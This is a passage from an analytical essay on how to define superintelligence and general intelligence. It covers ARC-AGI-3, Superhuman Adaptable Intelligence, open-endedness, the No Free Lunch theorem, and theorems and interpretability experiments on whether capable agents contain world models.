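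The official test uses no special harness and gives the model little instruction beyond telling it that it is playing a game and should win. With a harness from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its record of past moves, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough and that the harness contained human insight into particular ones. It expects developers to build the more general ideas into the models, as they did with step-by-step reasoning.

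Prior knowledge is still hard to equalise. The people in the study had no training for these games, but they had spent decades handling objects, and many must have played video games. The models had read far more than any person. Chollet's formula would adjust for both head starts, whereas the benchmark uses games meant to make them irrelevant.

ARC-AGI-3 has a low ceiling as a measure of superintelligence. A system beats the benchmark by matching the human baseline, and the scoring rules give credit for at most 15% more efficiency than that baseline. The foundation introduced this limit so that one lucky shortcut couldn't distort a game's score. Scores would have a ceiling even without the limit, because every level requires some minimum number of moves from a player who already knows the rules.

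### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the speed of learning to replace AGI as the field's goal. They sort definitions of AGI by which tasks they cover and by whether a system must already do those tasks or be able to learn them. They then judge whether each definition is feasible (a system could meet it in principle), internally consistent (a definition of general intelligence has to describe something general), and assessable (there is a clear way to measure progress).

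Goldfeder and colleagues find that the best-known definitions all fail. Legg and Hutter's is not feasible, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. Hendrycks's and Chollet's are inconsistent, because they take people as the model of generality and people are specialised. OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, has two entries. In the one credited to Morris and colleagues, it is inconsistent because valuable work is only part of all possible work. In the one credited to OpenAI, it is not assessable because testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. The two verdicts are compatible, because Goldfeder and colleagues list only one failing per entry even where they see several.

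The charge of inconsistency does little to weaken definitions of superintelligence, because it concerns the word "general", which Good and Bostrom didn't need. A system that beat every expert at virtually everything people care about would be just as powerful even if it were specialised in some wider sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI system can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They hope this definition satisfies their own feasibility criterion because the system doesn't need to have all the skills at once. Similarly, a student may be capable of becoming a surgeon or a concert pianist without having time to become both.

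Their proposal is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence. They expect systems that learn by playing against themselves, or by exploring simulations, to surpass people without imitating them. They also leave out Chollet's correction for prior knowledge. A system that has practised a thousand card games will learn the next one quickly, and Chollet's measure, unlike a measure of speed alone, lowers its score for that head start. Which measure is better depends on whether one is studying the system or using it, since a customer who just wants it to learn the game benefits from the earlier practice.

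SAI is harder to assess than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Testers measuring learning speed still have to choose which tasks the system should learn, and here too the set of possible tasks keeps growing. They also have to decide whether speed means hours, examples, actions or energy. For tasks beyond human reach, the definition includes only those with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidates and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. But it would greatly affect a test, because people who disagreed about utility would test different tasks.

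SAI depends on prior knowledge, because a system can learn a new task quickly only if it already knows a lot that applies to it. People can't label examples of everything in advance, so Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data. A network that acquires a world model this way can simulate possible actions and plan for a task it has never practised. The researchers prefer architectures such as JEPA and Dreamer 4, which predict compact summaries of the data.

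Even so, Goldfeder and colleagues don't make world models a condition of SAI, which they write "doesn't dictate a specific architecture". They reject the idea that one design should dominate and worry that the concentration on LLMs has narrowed research. But they also say that self-supervised learning fuelled the rise of GPT models, so the first half of their argument favours LLMs as much as the alternatives.

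### Sutskever's student

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) covers his conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he described the kind of system he had in mind as a "superintelligent 15-year-old". It would know very little at first but would be eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

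Patel compared this with the OpenAI Charter. He suggested that Sutskever meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever thought the term AGI had misled people. It arose in reaction to "narrow" programs such as chess computers, and it suggests a machine that can do everything from the start. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because every person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and keeps learning instead.

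Patel pointed out that copies of the student could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. This would produce one model that could do every job in the economy, even if it never improved its own learning algorithm. The system would be a superintelligence from its first day under a learning definition, but only later under an economic one. How much later would depend on how well the copies could merge their knowledge and how much of each job takes months of practice to learn.

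Sutskever expected the methods of the time to go some distance and then "peter out", because models generalised much less reliably than people. The Decoder (2025) reports that he softened this a few days later, saying that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing. The rapid progress of the following year bears out his prediction of continued improvement, but it doesn't settle whether something important is missing, because a model can get much better at its tasks without learning any more efficiently.

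### Open-endedness

In ARC-AGI-3 and in Sutskever's picture, someone else provides the tasks a system learns, which are games in the first and jobs in the second. People also find new problems for themselves. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that a superintelligence must also do this, by making new discoveries indefinitely.

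They define open-endedness relative to an observer who studies a system's products, such as designs or theorems, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product T after studying the first t. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, some product T′ after T is harder to predict, meaning ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if studying more products always makes a given later product easier to predict, meaning ℓ(t, T) falls as t rises. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

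A television showing random static doesn't meet this definition, because the observer soon learns how often each kind of dot appears and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static also fails, because studying the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft, which would be open-ended for an engineering student. A mouse would find each design new but could learn nothing from it, and an alien expert might find nothing new.

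AlphaGo meets the definition within Go. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised professional players. People who studied its play got better at beating it, but later versions surprised them again. AdA, an agent trained on billions of variations of simulated tasks, was open-ended for about a month of training, then its new abilities began to level off. Hughes and colleagues judged that the LLMs of 2024 were not open-ended because they learned from a fixed body of data. An observer who had mastered the same data would eventually have nothing left to learn from them.

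They argue that open-endedness is essential to artificial superhuman intelligence, which must do a wide range of tasks better than any human. People accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes them must be capable of it too. This conclusion depends on counting endless invention among the tasks. Otherwise, a system could beat everybody at every existing job, stop developing, and still meet most capability definitions.

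Open-endedness also depends on an observer being able to learn from the system's discoveries. If those discoveries became too advanced for anyone to follow, the system would stop being open-ended from a human point of view just as it became most powerful. Hughes and colleagues accept this and see it as a reason to build systems that teach people what they have found, since people can't supervise work they don't understand.

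Hughes and colleagues' judgement of LLMs has held up less well than their definition. They had already noted that developers retrain models on new data and that a model can combine ideas in new ways within a long conversation. Developers have since used much more reinforcement learning, so models no longer learn only from a fixed body of data. The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026 was new, and mathematicians can learn from it. No finite list of discoveries can show that more will always follow, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only over a limited period.

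### The No Free Lunch theorem

All these proposals assume that one system could learn a very wide range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that complete generality is possible, and their main mathematical reason is the No Free Lunch theorem. In one version of the theorem, every learner has the same average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen when all possible problems are weighted equally.

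Suppose a system has finished training and has to answer yes or no to two new questions. There are four possible answer keys. The table shows how many answers each prediction gets right:

| Prediction | Key: yes, yes | Key: yes, no | Key: no, yes | Key: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

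If the four keys are equally likely, every prediction gets one answer right on average. In that case, the training examples carry no information about the new ones, so neither the system's ability nor its training data makes a difference.

Now suppose that all the training answers were "yes" and that the world tends to follow simple patterns. The key "yes, yes" might then have a probability of 1/2, "no, no" 1/4, and the two mixed keys 1/8 each. On average, predicting "yes, yes" gets 1.25 answers right, a mixed prediction gets 1, and "no, no" gets 0.75. A learner that favors simple patterns therefore does better than the others when those patterns are more likely.

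*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the real world is like this. Almost all possible data is random noise. Among strings of ones and zeros of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string. Real data sets, and the rules that connect their questions to their answers, are far more compressible than that.

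Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simplicity well outside the areas they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The images had no meaningful shapes, yet the networks learned rules that held for new cases. The language model GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions. Even untrained language models, with random settings, had some preference for simple sequences.

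Another version of the theorem still applies: for every learner, there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. No system can therefore be the best at everything. But a superintelligence, as Bostrom and most others define it, only has to excel at problems that interest people, and those problems have much structure in common. The theorem doesn't rule out such a system, just as it doesn't rule out a high Legg-Hutter score.

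Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited energy. If a system divides a finite amount of effort among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with the others. Suppose there are ten tasks and 100 units of effort. Ten specialists can spend 10 units each. A generalist might spend 60 units on knowledge that the tasks share and 4 on each task separately. If a tenth of the shared knowledge is useful for any given task, the generalist has the equivalent of 10 units for it (6 + 4), the same as the specialist. If half is useful, the generalist has 34 (30 + 4). Experiments must determine how much knowledge carries over between tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help as well as harm.

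### LeCun, Hassabis and Musk

The same disagreement became a public quarrel in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him arguing that people seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can imagine, and there are many they can't. His favourite example was chess, at which he said people "suck" because they can't remember and search enough positions.

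Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes Hassabis's argument. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he maintained that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and so could in principle learn anything computable. He added that although the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 at all. Elon Musk wrote that Hassabis was right.

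In their February 2026 paper, LeCun and his co-authors answered that they hadn't confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, people's limited memory and lifespan let them deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People are good at what evolution required, such as walking and recognising objects, and they call chess hard mainly because they are bad at it. They also can't find their way by echolocation, as some animals do.

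Each side chose a standard that makes its conclusion easy to reach. A home computer from the 1980s could also carry out any computation with enough added memory and time, so being a Turing machine in principle is very weak evidence of intelligence. And if generality means solving most of all possible problems with limited resources, nothing could be general, since most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Fast Company reports the reply that people are still generalists compared with a calculator. That comparison treats generality as a matter of degree, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do, and it is the only one of the three standards that could help rank two machines.

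Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about the state of the technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun denied that LLMs were a path to it. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they were discussing.

### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the strongest systems to be specialists, and say that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold the laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, whose developers chose its training data and architecture solely to predict protein structures. They find the same pattern in biology, where an organism that can live in many environments rarely has the ideal traits for any of them. In machine learning, a network can perform worse on tasks that compete for the same part of it.

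There is also historical evidence on the other side: Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers once designed separate methods for each kind of data, such as one for finding the topics of documents and another for detecting shapes in pictures. Neural networks replaced these methods, and a single design, the transformer, has since taken over work that used to need several kinds of network. This is evidence for general methods rather than for a general system. For example, AlphaZero's learning algorithm surpassed the leading specialist programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its developers trained a separate network for each game.

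Goldfeder and colleagues can accept all of that. They agree with computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from training only on proteins.

LLMs are harder for them to accommodate, because one trained network has replaced many specialised products. Translation, summarising and programming all draw on knowledge of language and the world, so training for one helps with the others. Predicting a protein's shape uses much less of that knowledge and depends on specialised data. It is reasonable to expect generalists to do better where tasks have a lot in common or examples are scarce, as with Ngo's chief executive, and specialists to remain competitive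 where a task has its own plentiful data and a fixed goal.

A contest between systems can't settle part of the disagreement. Many large models send each input to only some of their internal parts, and Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation. They predict that a system which folds both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". If a general model overtook AlphaFold, they could say it had developed a protein specialist inside it. Their claim would then be compatible with a single system being the best in the world at everything people care about.

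General agents can also use specialists as tools. An LLM agent can run AlphaFold instead of predicting protein structures itself. Goldfeder and colleagues favour combining specialists in this way, much as Drexler did. An agent that could also build and train a new specialist for each unfamiliar task would satisfy the definition of SAI if it did so fast enough, even though every specialist was narrow.

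## Do capable general systems already contain world models?

If a system must have a world model to outperform people at nearly everything, adding a world model requirement to a capability definition of superintelligence would not change which systems qualify.

The answer depends largely on what it means to "have" a world model. The weakest claim is that researchers can decode one by reconstructing facts about the environment from a system's behaviour or internal activity. The system may not use this information, just as a tree doesn't use the record of past rainfall that scientists decode from its rings. A stronger claim is that the system uses the model, so that altering the model changes what the system does. The strongest is that the model is accurate enough to remain useful when conditions change, as a driver's knowledge of a city does when a road is closed.

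### The good regulator theorem

An early argument that models are unavoidable comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anything that controls a system well, whether a brain or an airport control tower, must be a model of that system. Designers had previously treated modelling as optional.

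Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. Take a thermostat that observes the weather and then heats the room, cools it or does nothing. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how spread out the possible results are. Suppose the thermostat sometimes heats and sometimes does nothing on cold days, with different results. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common result. The best possible thermostat therefore never mixes actions that have different results in the same weather. If several actions have the same result, the simplest thermostat sticks to one of them. The weather then fully determines what the thermostat does, and in this sense Conant and Ashby call it a model.

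If the thermostat is in a room so well insulated that the temperature never changes with everything switched off, the best and simplest policy is to do nothing, whatever the weather. That policy meets the theorem's definition of a model, although it contains no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the same objection about regulators that always do the same thing. It also notes that a thermostat that reliably brings the room to 350°F (about 177°C) would count as a "good" regulator, because the resulting temperature has very low entropy.

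The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* considers the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks because its premises are so unlikely to hold in practice.

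One way to keep the theorem is to define "model" more weakly. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved that whenever an agent regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently as it senses more. These beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial, as they would be for the thermostat that does nothing.

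John Wentworth instead kept a stronger meaning of "model" and added conditions. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), the regulator gets information at one time, has to store as little of it as possible, and only later learns which of many problems it must solve. This is like reading about a city in the morning and learning in the afternoon which errand to run. If the possible errands are varied enough, the shortest notes that always allow the best decision amount to a full set of probabilities for what the city is like, which is a model of the city.

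### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result based on variety. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability of an action having a given outcome never changes.

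A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a state at the next step or reaching it eventually, and its depth is the number of subgoals. Goals can offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must succeed at least 60% of the time.

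To see how choices reveal a model, suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. The researchers don't know this figure and want to learn it from the robot, so they have it commit to one of two goals by pressing a button. If it presses the blue button, it succeeds if the door opens at most r times in ten pushes. If it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

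When r is 6, a perfect robot presses red, which has a 65% chance of success against blue's 35%. When r is 7, it switches to blue, whose chance has risen to 62%. A perfect robot switches at that point only if the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes instead of ten, the range is about one percentage point wide. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the researchers can build a complete model of the environment without looking inside the robot.

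An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. Making the goals a hundred times longer reduces this limit to a tenth. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent, must contain a model within the same error limit if it achieves that rate on goals nine times as long.

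The guarantee is weak for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the same n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allow an error of 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. For the theorem to guarantee that a superintelligence can foresee unusual accidents, the system would need to be competent at much longer goals.

Short-sighted agents don't need a world model. If a goal has to be achieved by the next action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same door whether the two doors opened 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at such goals.

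Few kinds of superintelligence could lack a world model under this exception. A system that runs a company or a research project has to pursue long-term goals. An oracle only answers questions and never acts, but if it can correctly say what would happen after any action, it already is a world model.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The world models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

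The proof shows only that a world model can be decoded from an agent, although the paper's title says that agents "contain" one. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that agents use the model, for instance to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, because researchers could read the same probabilities off it. Leike and Hutter described a similar table of AIXI's actions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a capable system will meet a definition that requires it to simulate the future.

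The guarantee also covers new goals in an unchanged environment, but a change in the environment can require further knowledge. Richens and colleagues give the example of two variables that always change together. An agent can predict both and achieve any goal that involves them without knowing which causes the other. If somebody interferes with one of them, the agent needs to know which is the cause.

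Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if an imperfect agent's choices depend only on its goal and current state, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently long goals. This happens because small deficits multiply, so an agent that is 1% worse than the best possible one at some step will be about 95% worse at a goal that repeats the step 300 times. The result limits how far anyone can extend the argument of Richens and colleagues towards a perfect world model, but it doesn't refute their theorem, which sets a maximum goal length.

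Lu and colleagues expect real agents to know some parts of their environment well and others badly. An agent buying something online must understand the login page and the checkout, but can be wrong about pages it never needs. They therefore test one transition at a time, which gives tighter limits on the error. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.02 and n = 50, the error is at most 0.015, compared with 0.094 in the original theorem. The tester must know a transition's true probability before the procedure can certify it, so the procedure checks whether the agent knows what the tester already knows.

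Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. Both conditions usually hold for LLM agents, so the extended result comes closer to describing them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of test goals, not in the worst case.

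*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) accepts the theorem but calls the theorem's class of goals unnatural. It instead studies an agent that maximises a single reward, which holds only part of the information about its world. A narrow system that is superhuman at one job may therefore contain only the information that job requires, which is much less than a general agent would need in the same environment.

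In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extracted world models from "model-free" agents, which learn how much reward each action will eventually bring but are not trained to predict what happens next. In a maze with one goal, these reward estimates amount to distances from the goal. If two squares are equally far from the goal, the estimates may not show which of them an action leads to. Estimates for several goals usually do, much as distances to several landmarks fix a position on a map.

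In a simulated four-room house, the researchers needed only one goal to recover an almost perfect model when every move worked as intended, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Agents that performed better almost always had more accurate models (rank correlation of 0.98).

Letcher and colleagues also extracted a model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm. The agent had trained on only four goals, each a position for the arm to reach. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the extracted model, and it was nearly optimal at making the arm reach particular speeds in the original simulation. The first agent therefore contained enough information for the speed task, but the researchers had to extract it and train a new policy to use it.

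### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can test whether a neural network uses its world model by looking inside the network and making changes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, which is difficult because a single move can flip many pieces and change which moves are legal elsewhere.

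According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Othello-GPT might either rely on superficial statistics about which moves tend to follow which or keep track of the board. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it did so with high accuracy. When they changed that activity to represent a different board, Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed accordingly.

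Their probe was non-linear, and simpler linear probes did badly. This left open the possibility that the probe was powerful enough to reconstruct part of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that the network encodes squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Once they looked for these categories, a linear probe could read the board, and they could control the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors.

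Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to other networks in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

Othello-GPT is therefore good evidence that a network trained only to predict a sequence can build and use an internal representation. But a record of the current board is not by itself a model in Craik's sense. Richens and colleagues likewise distinguish representing a state from predicting how it will change.

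### The taxi map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by studying taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained networks modelled on GPT-2 to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and the turns so far. The most accurate network, trained on random routes, predicted a legal turn 99% of the time.

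The researchers then drew the map that the network's routes implied. They used real streets wherever a route allowed it, but still had to add streets with physically impossible directions. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result. The network's directions also became much worse when the researchers forced detours by making it take an unhelpful turn three quarters of the time.

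Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a good map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of the moves they tested, they could decode which intersection the move led to.

To show that the network uses the map, the researchers edited the taxi's encoded position so that it matched a different intersection, next to the destination. In 93% of 200 scenes, the network then chose the turn that would have been right from there. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of scenes when they inserted a random intersection instead. They also found that the network encodes the direction to the destination. When they removed this encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

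The problem was that the network sometimes lost track of its position on the map. It packs more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their representations overlap. On unfamiliar rides, the signal for the current position gets weaker, and the network can confuse one intersection with another. It then makes a turn that exists at the other intersection but not at the one where it actually is. A map inferred from these errors could well look stranger than one inferred from random errors, which may be why the 2024 check was misleading.

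The tests were also harder than they looked, because training rides started nine moves from their destination, whereas the rides used to draw the map typically started 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours rose from 63% to 72%. The network had an accurate map and used it, but it did not reliably handle changed conditions, since more than a quarter of detours still failed.

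The training data made a large difference. A network of the same size, trained for the same time on near-shortest routes instead of random ones, had a reliable code for only 17% of intersections and completed 0.2% of detours. Predicting only efficient routes seems to require little knowledge of the rest of the city. This fits the theoretical results, in which an agent has to learn a model if it must achieve a variety of goals.

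### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has also learned the law behind them. They gave the trained network a small amount of data for a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should tend to extrapolate in terms of forces.

The network predicted orbits very accurately but didn't extrapolate in this way. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), gravitational force did not appear in the network's internal representations, even after training on 20 billion tokens. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler could similarly describe the shape of an orbit very well but did not have the law that explains it. Kepler's ellipses work for one planet orbiting one star but fail when a second star is added, while Newton's law still gives the right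 answer.

The network thus had a model that was good enough for its training task but too narrow for related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found that networks that extrapolated in line with the true model did better when trained on new tasks that depended on that model.

They found another kind of narrowness in Othello, where networks tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next, and so to treat different boards with the same legal moves alike. A network can use this apparent shortcut and still have a map. Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network also grouped intersections by their legal turns, but could still tell almost all of them apart. The grouping even helped, because confusing two intersections does no immediate harm if the same turns are legal at both.

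### From small networks to large ones

The findings about orbits, taxis and Othello all come from networks trained on a single kind of data, and most of the networks were about the size of GPT-2. These findings can't show that the largest current models have the same weaknesses, because those models train on far more varied data, and the taxi results suggest that variety matters a great deal.

Evidence about large models is less direct. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to simulate LLM agents' environments by predicting how an environment will respond to an agent's action. This shows that developers can train a language model to be a world model in Craik's sense, but not that an ordinary LLM already contains one. The project started from the view that language agents still lacked a general-purpose world model.

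Large models can also fail to use what they have learned. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed useful representations from the text they were given, but sometimes did not use those representations when needed.

Performance on long tasks, by contrast, suggests that capable general systems do contain world models. The best public models reach METR time horizons of up to 27 hours, which requires getting many dependent steps right. If the theorem of Richens and colleagues carries over even roughly, such agents must contain a great deal of information about how software responds to their actions. But METR's tasks don't include the either-or goals used in the proof, and success with software doesn't show how well the same model could predict a chemical reaction or a falling cup. A large model can also write down its world model, as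 GPT-6 Astra has done, so that people can read it without a probe.

The table shows which claims each line of evidence supports:

| | Can researchers decode a model? | Does the system use it? | Does it survive changed conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, theorem | Yes, from the agent's choices | Not shown | New goals only, in the same environment |
| Letcher and colleagues, simulated arm | Yes, from its reward estimates | Not shown | A second policy could use it for new goals |
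| Othello-GPT | Yes | Yes, edits change its moves | Doubtful, given how such networks extrapolate |
| Beckmann and colleagues, taxi network | Yes | Yes, edits change its turns | Partly, since many detours fail |
| Vafa, Chang and colleagues, orbits | Predicts orbits, but no sign of Newton's force | Not shown for force | No, it extrapolates badly to related tasks |

### Telling a model from a set of shortcuts

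A large enough collection of shortcuts can imitate a world model on any fixed test, but the difference should appear when one fact changes. Manhattan's 4,516 intersections give more than 20 million pairs of starting points and destinations. If a bridge closes, a system with a map has to change one entry, and all its routes across the bridge should change too, while a system that relies on separate shortcuts has to correct them one by one.

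In a good test, the testers would therefore tell the system about the closure once, or let it run into the barrier on a single ride. They would then ask for routes between many other places and count how many avoid the bridge without a needless detour. They would have to choose the closure at random after training, so that nobody could have prepared the system for it. The same test works for an LLM agent in an unfamiliar game or piece of software, where the testers can change one rule and see whether the agent works out the consequences.

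The taxi dispute shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to judge whether a network has a world model. One of the original tests checked whether the network allowed the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same intersection. A failure seemed to mean that the network didn't represent the two positions as the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs of routes, including 94 that had failed the test, and found that the network had correctly encoded the shared intersection in every pair. The failures arose later, on the onward journey.

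The test should therefore include an edit to the system's internal representation of the bridge. If deleting the bridge from that representation redirects the same routes as announcing the closure, and a random edit of equal size doesn't, the system is using a map and can revise it. The teleportation experiment was similar, but it changed the taxi's apparent location, not the streets.

The hardest case to judge would be a system that handles every change correctly although nobody can find a world model inside it. It would qualify under a capability definition. A supporter of the world-model view could argue that the probes tested for the wrong encoding, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did when they tested for black and white pieces.

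## Should physical skill count?

A language model can contain an accurate map of Manhattan and still be unable to drive a taxi. Most general-ability definitions don't count this inability against it. Good wrote only of intellectual activities, and Morris and colleagues limit their grid to non-physical tasks. Supporters of world models, however, tend to treat seeing, moving and handling objects as central to intelligence.

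Arguments for including physical skill mix two claims. One is that physical skill is itself part of intelligence, so a clumsy system falls short however well it reasons. The other is that a system has to learn from the physical world to become intelligent, even if it never needs to move anything afterwards. Different evidence bears on each claim.

### The case for including it

Tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that computers could play draughts and do well on intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both without conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels harder than it is. Goldfeder and colleagues give a similar evolutionary explanation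 for why people call chess hard.

Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* states Moravec's paradox as the claim that reasoning needs little computation and basic sensorimotor skills need a lot. That version has held up poorly, because LLMs use enormous amounts of computation to reason. Moravec's original observation has held up better. If he was right, a definition that covers only cognitive tasks leaves out some of the hardest things brains do, because people don't notice themselves doing them.

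LeCun's argument from data is about learning. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, Dina reports, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He had posted the arithmetic in 2024:

- **Text:** 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading for 12 hours a day would need about 100,000 years to get through it.
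- **Vision:** 16,000 waking hours in four years × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

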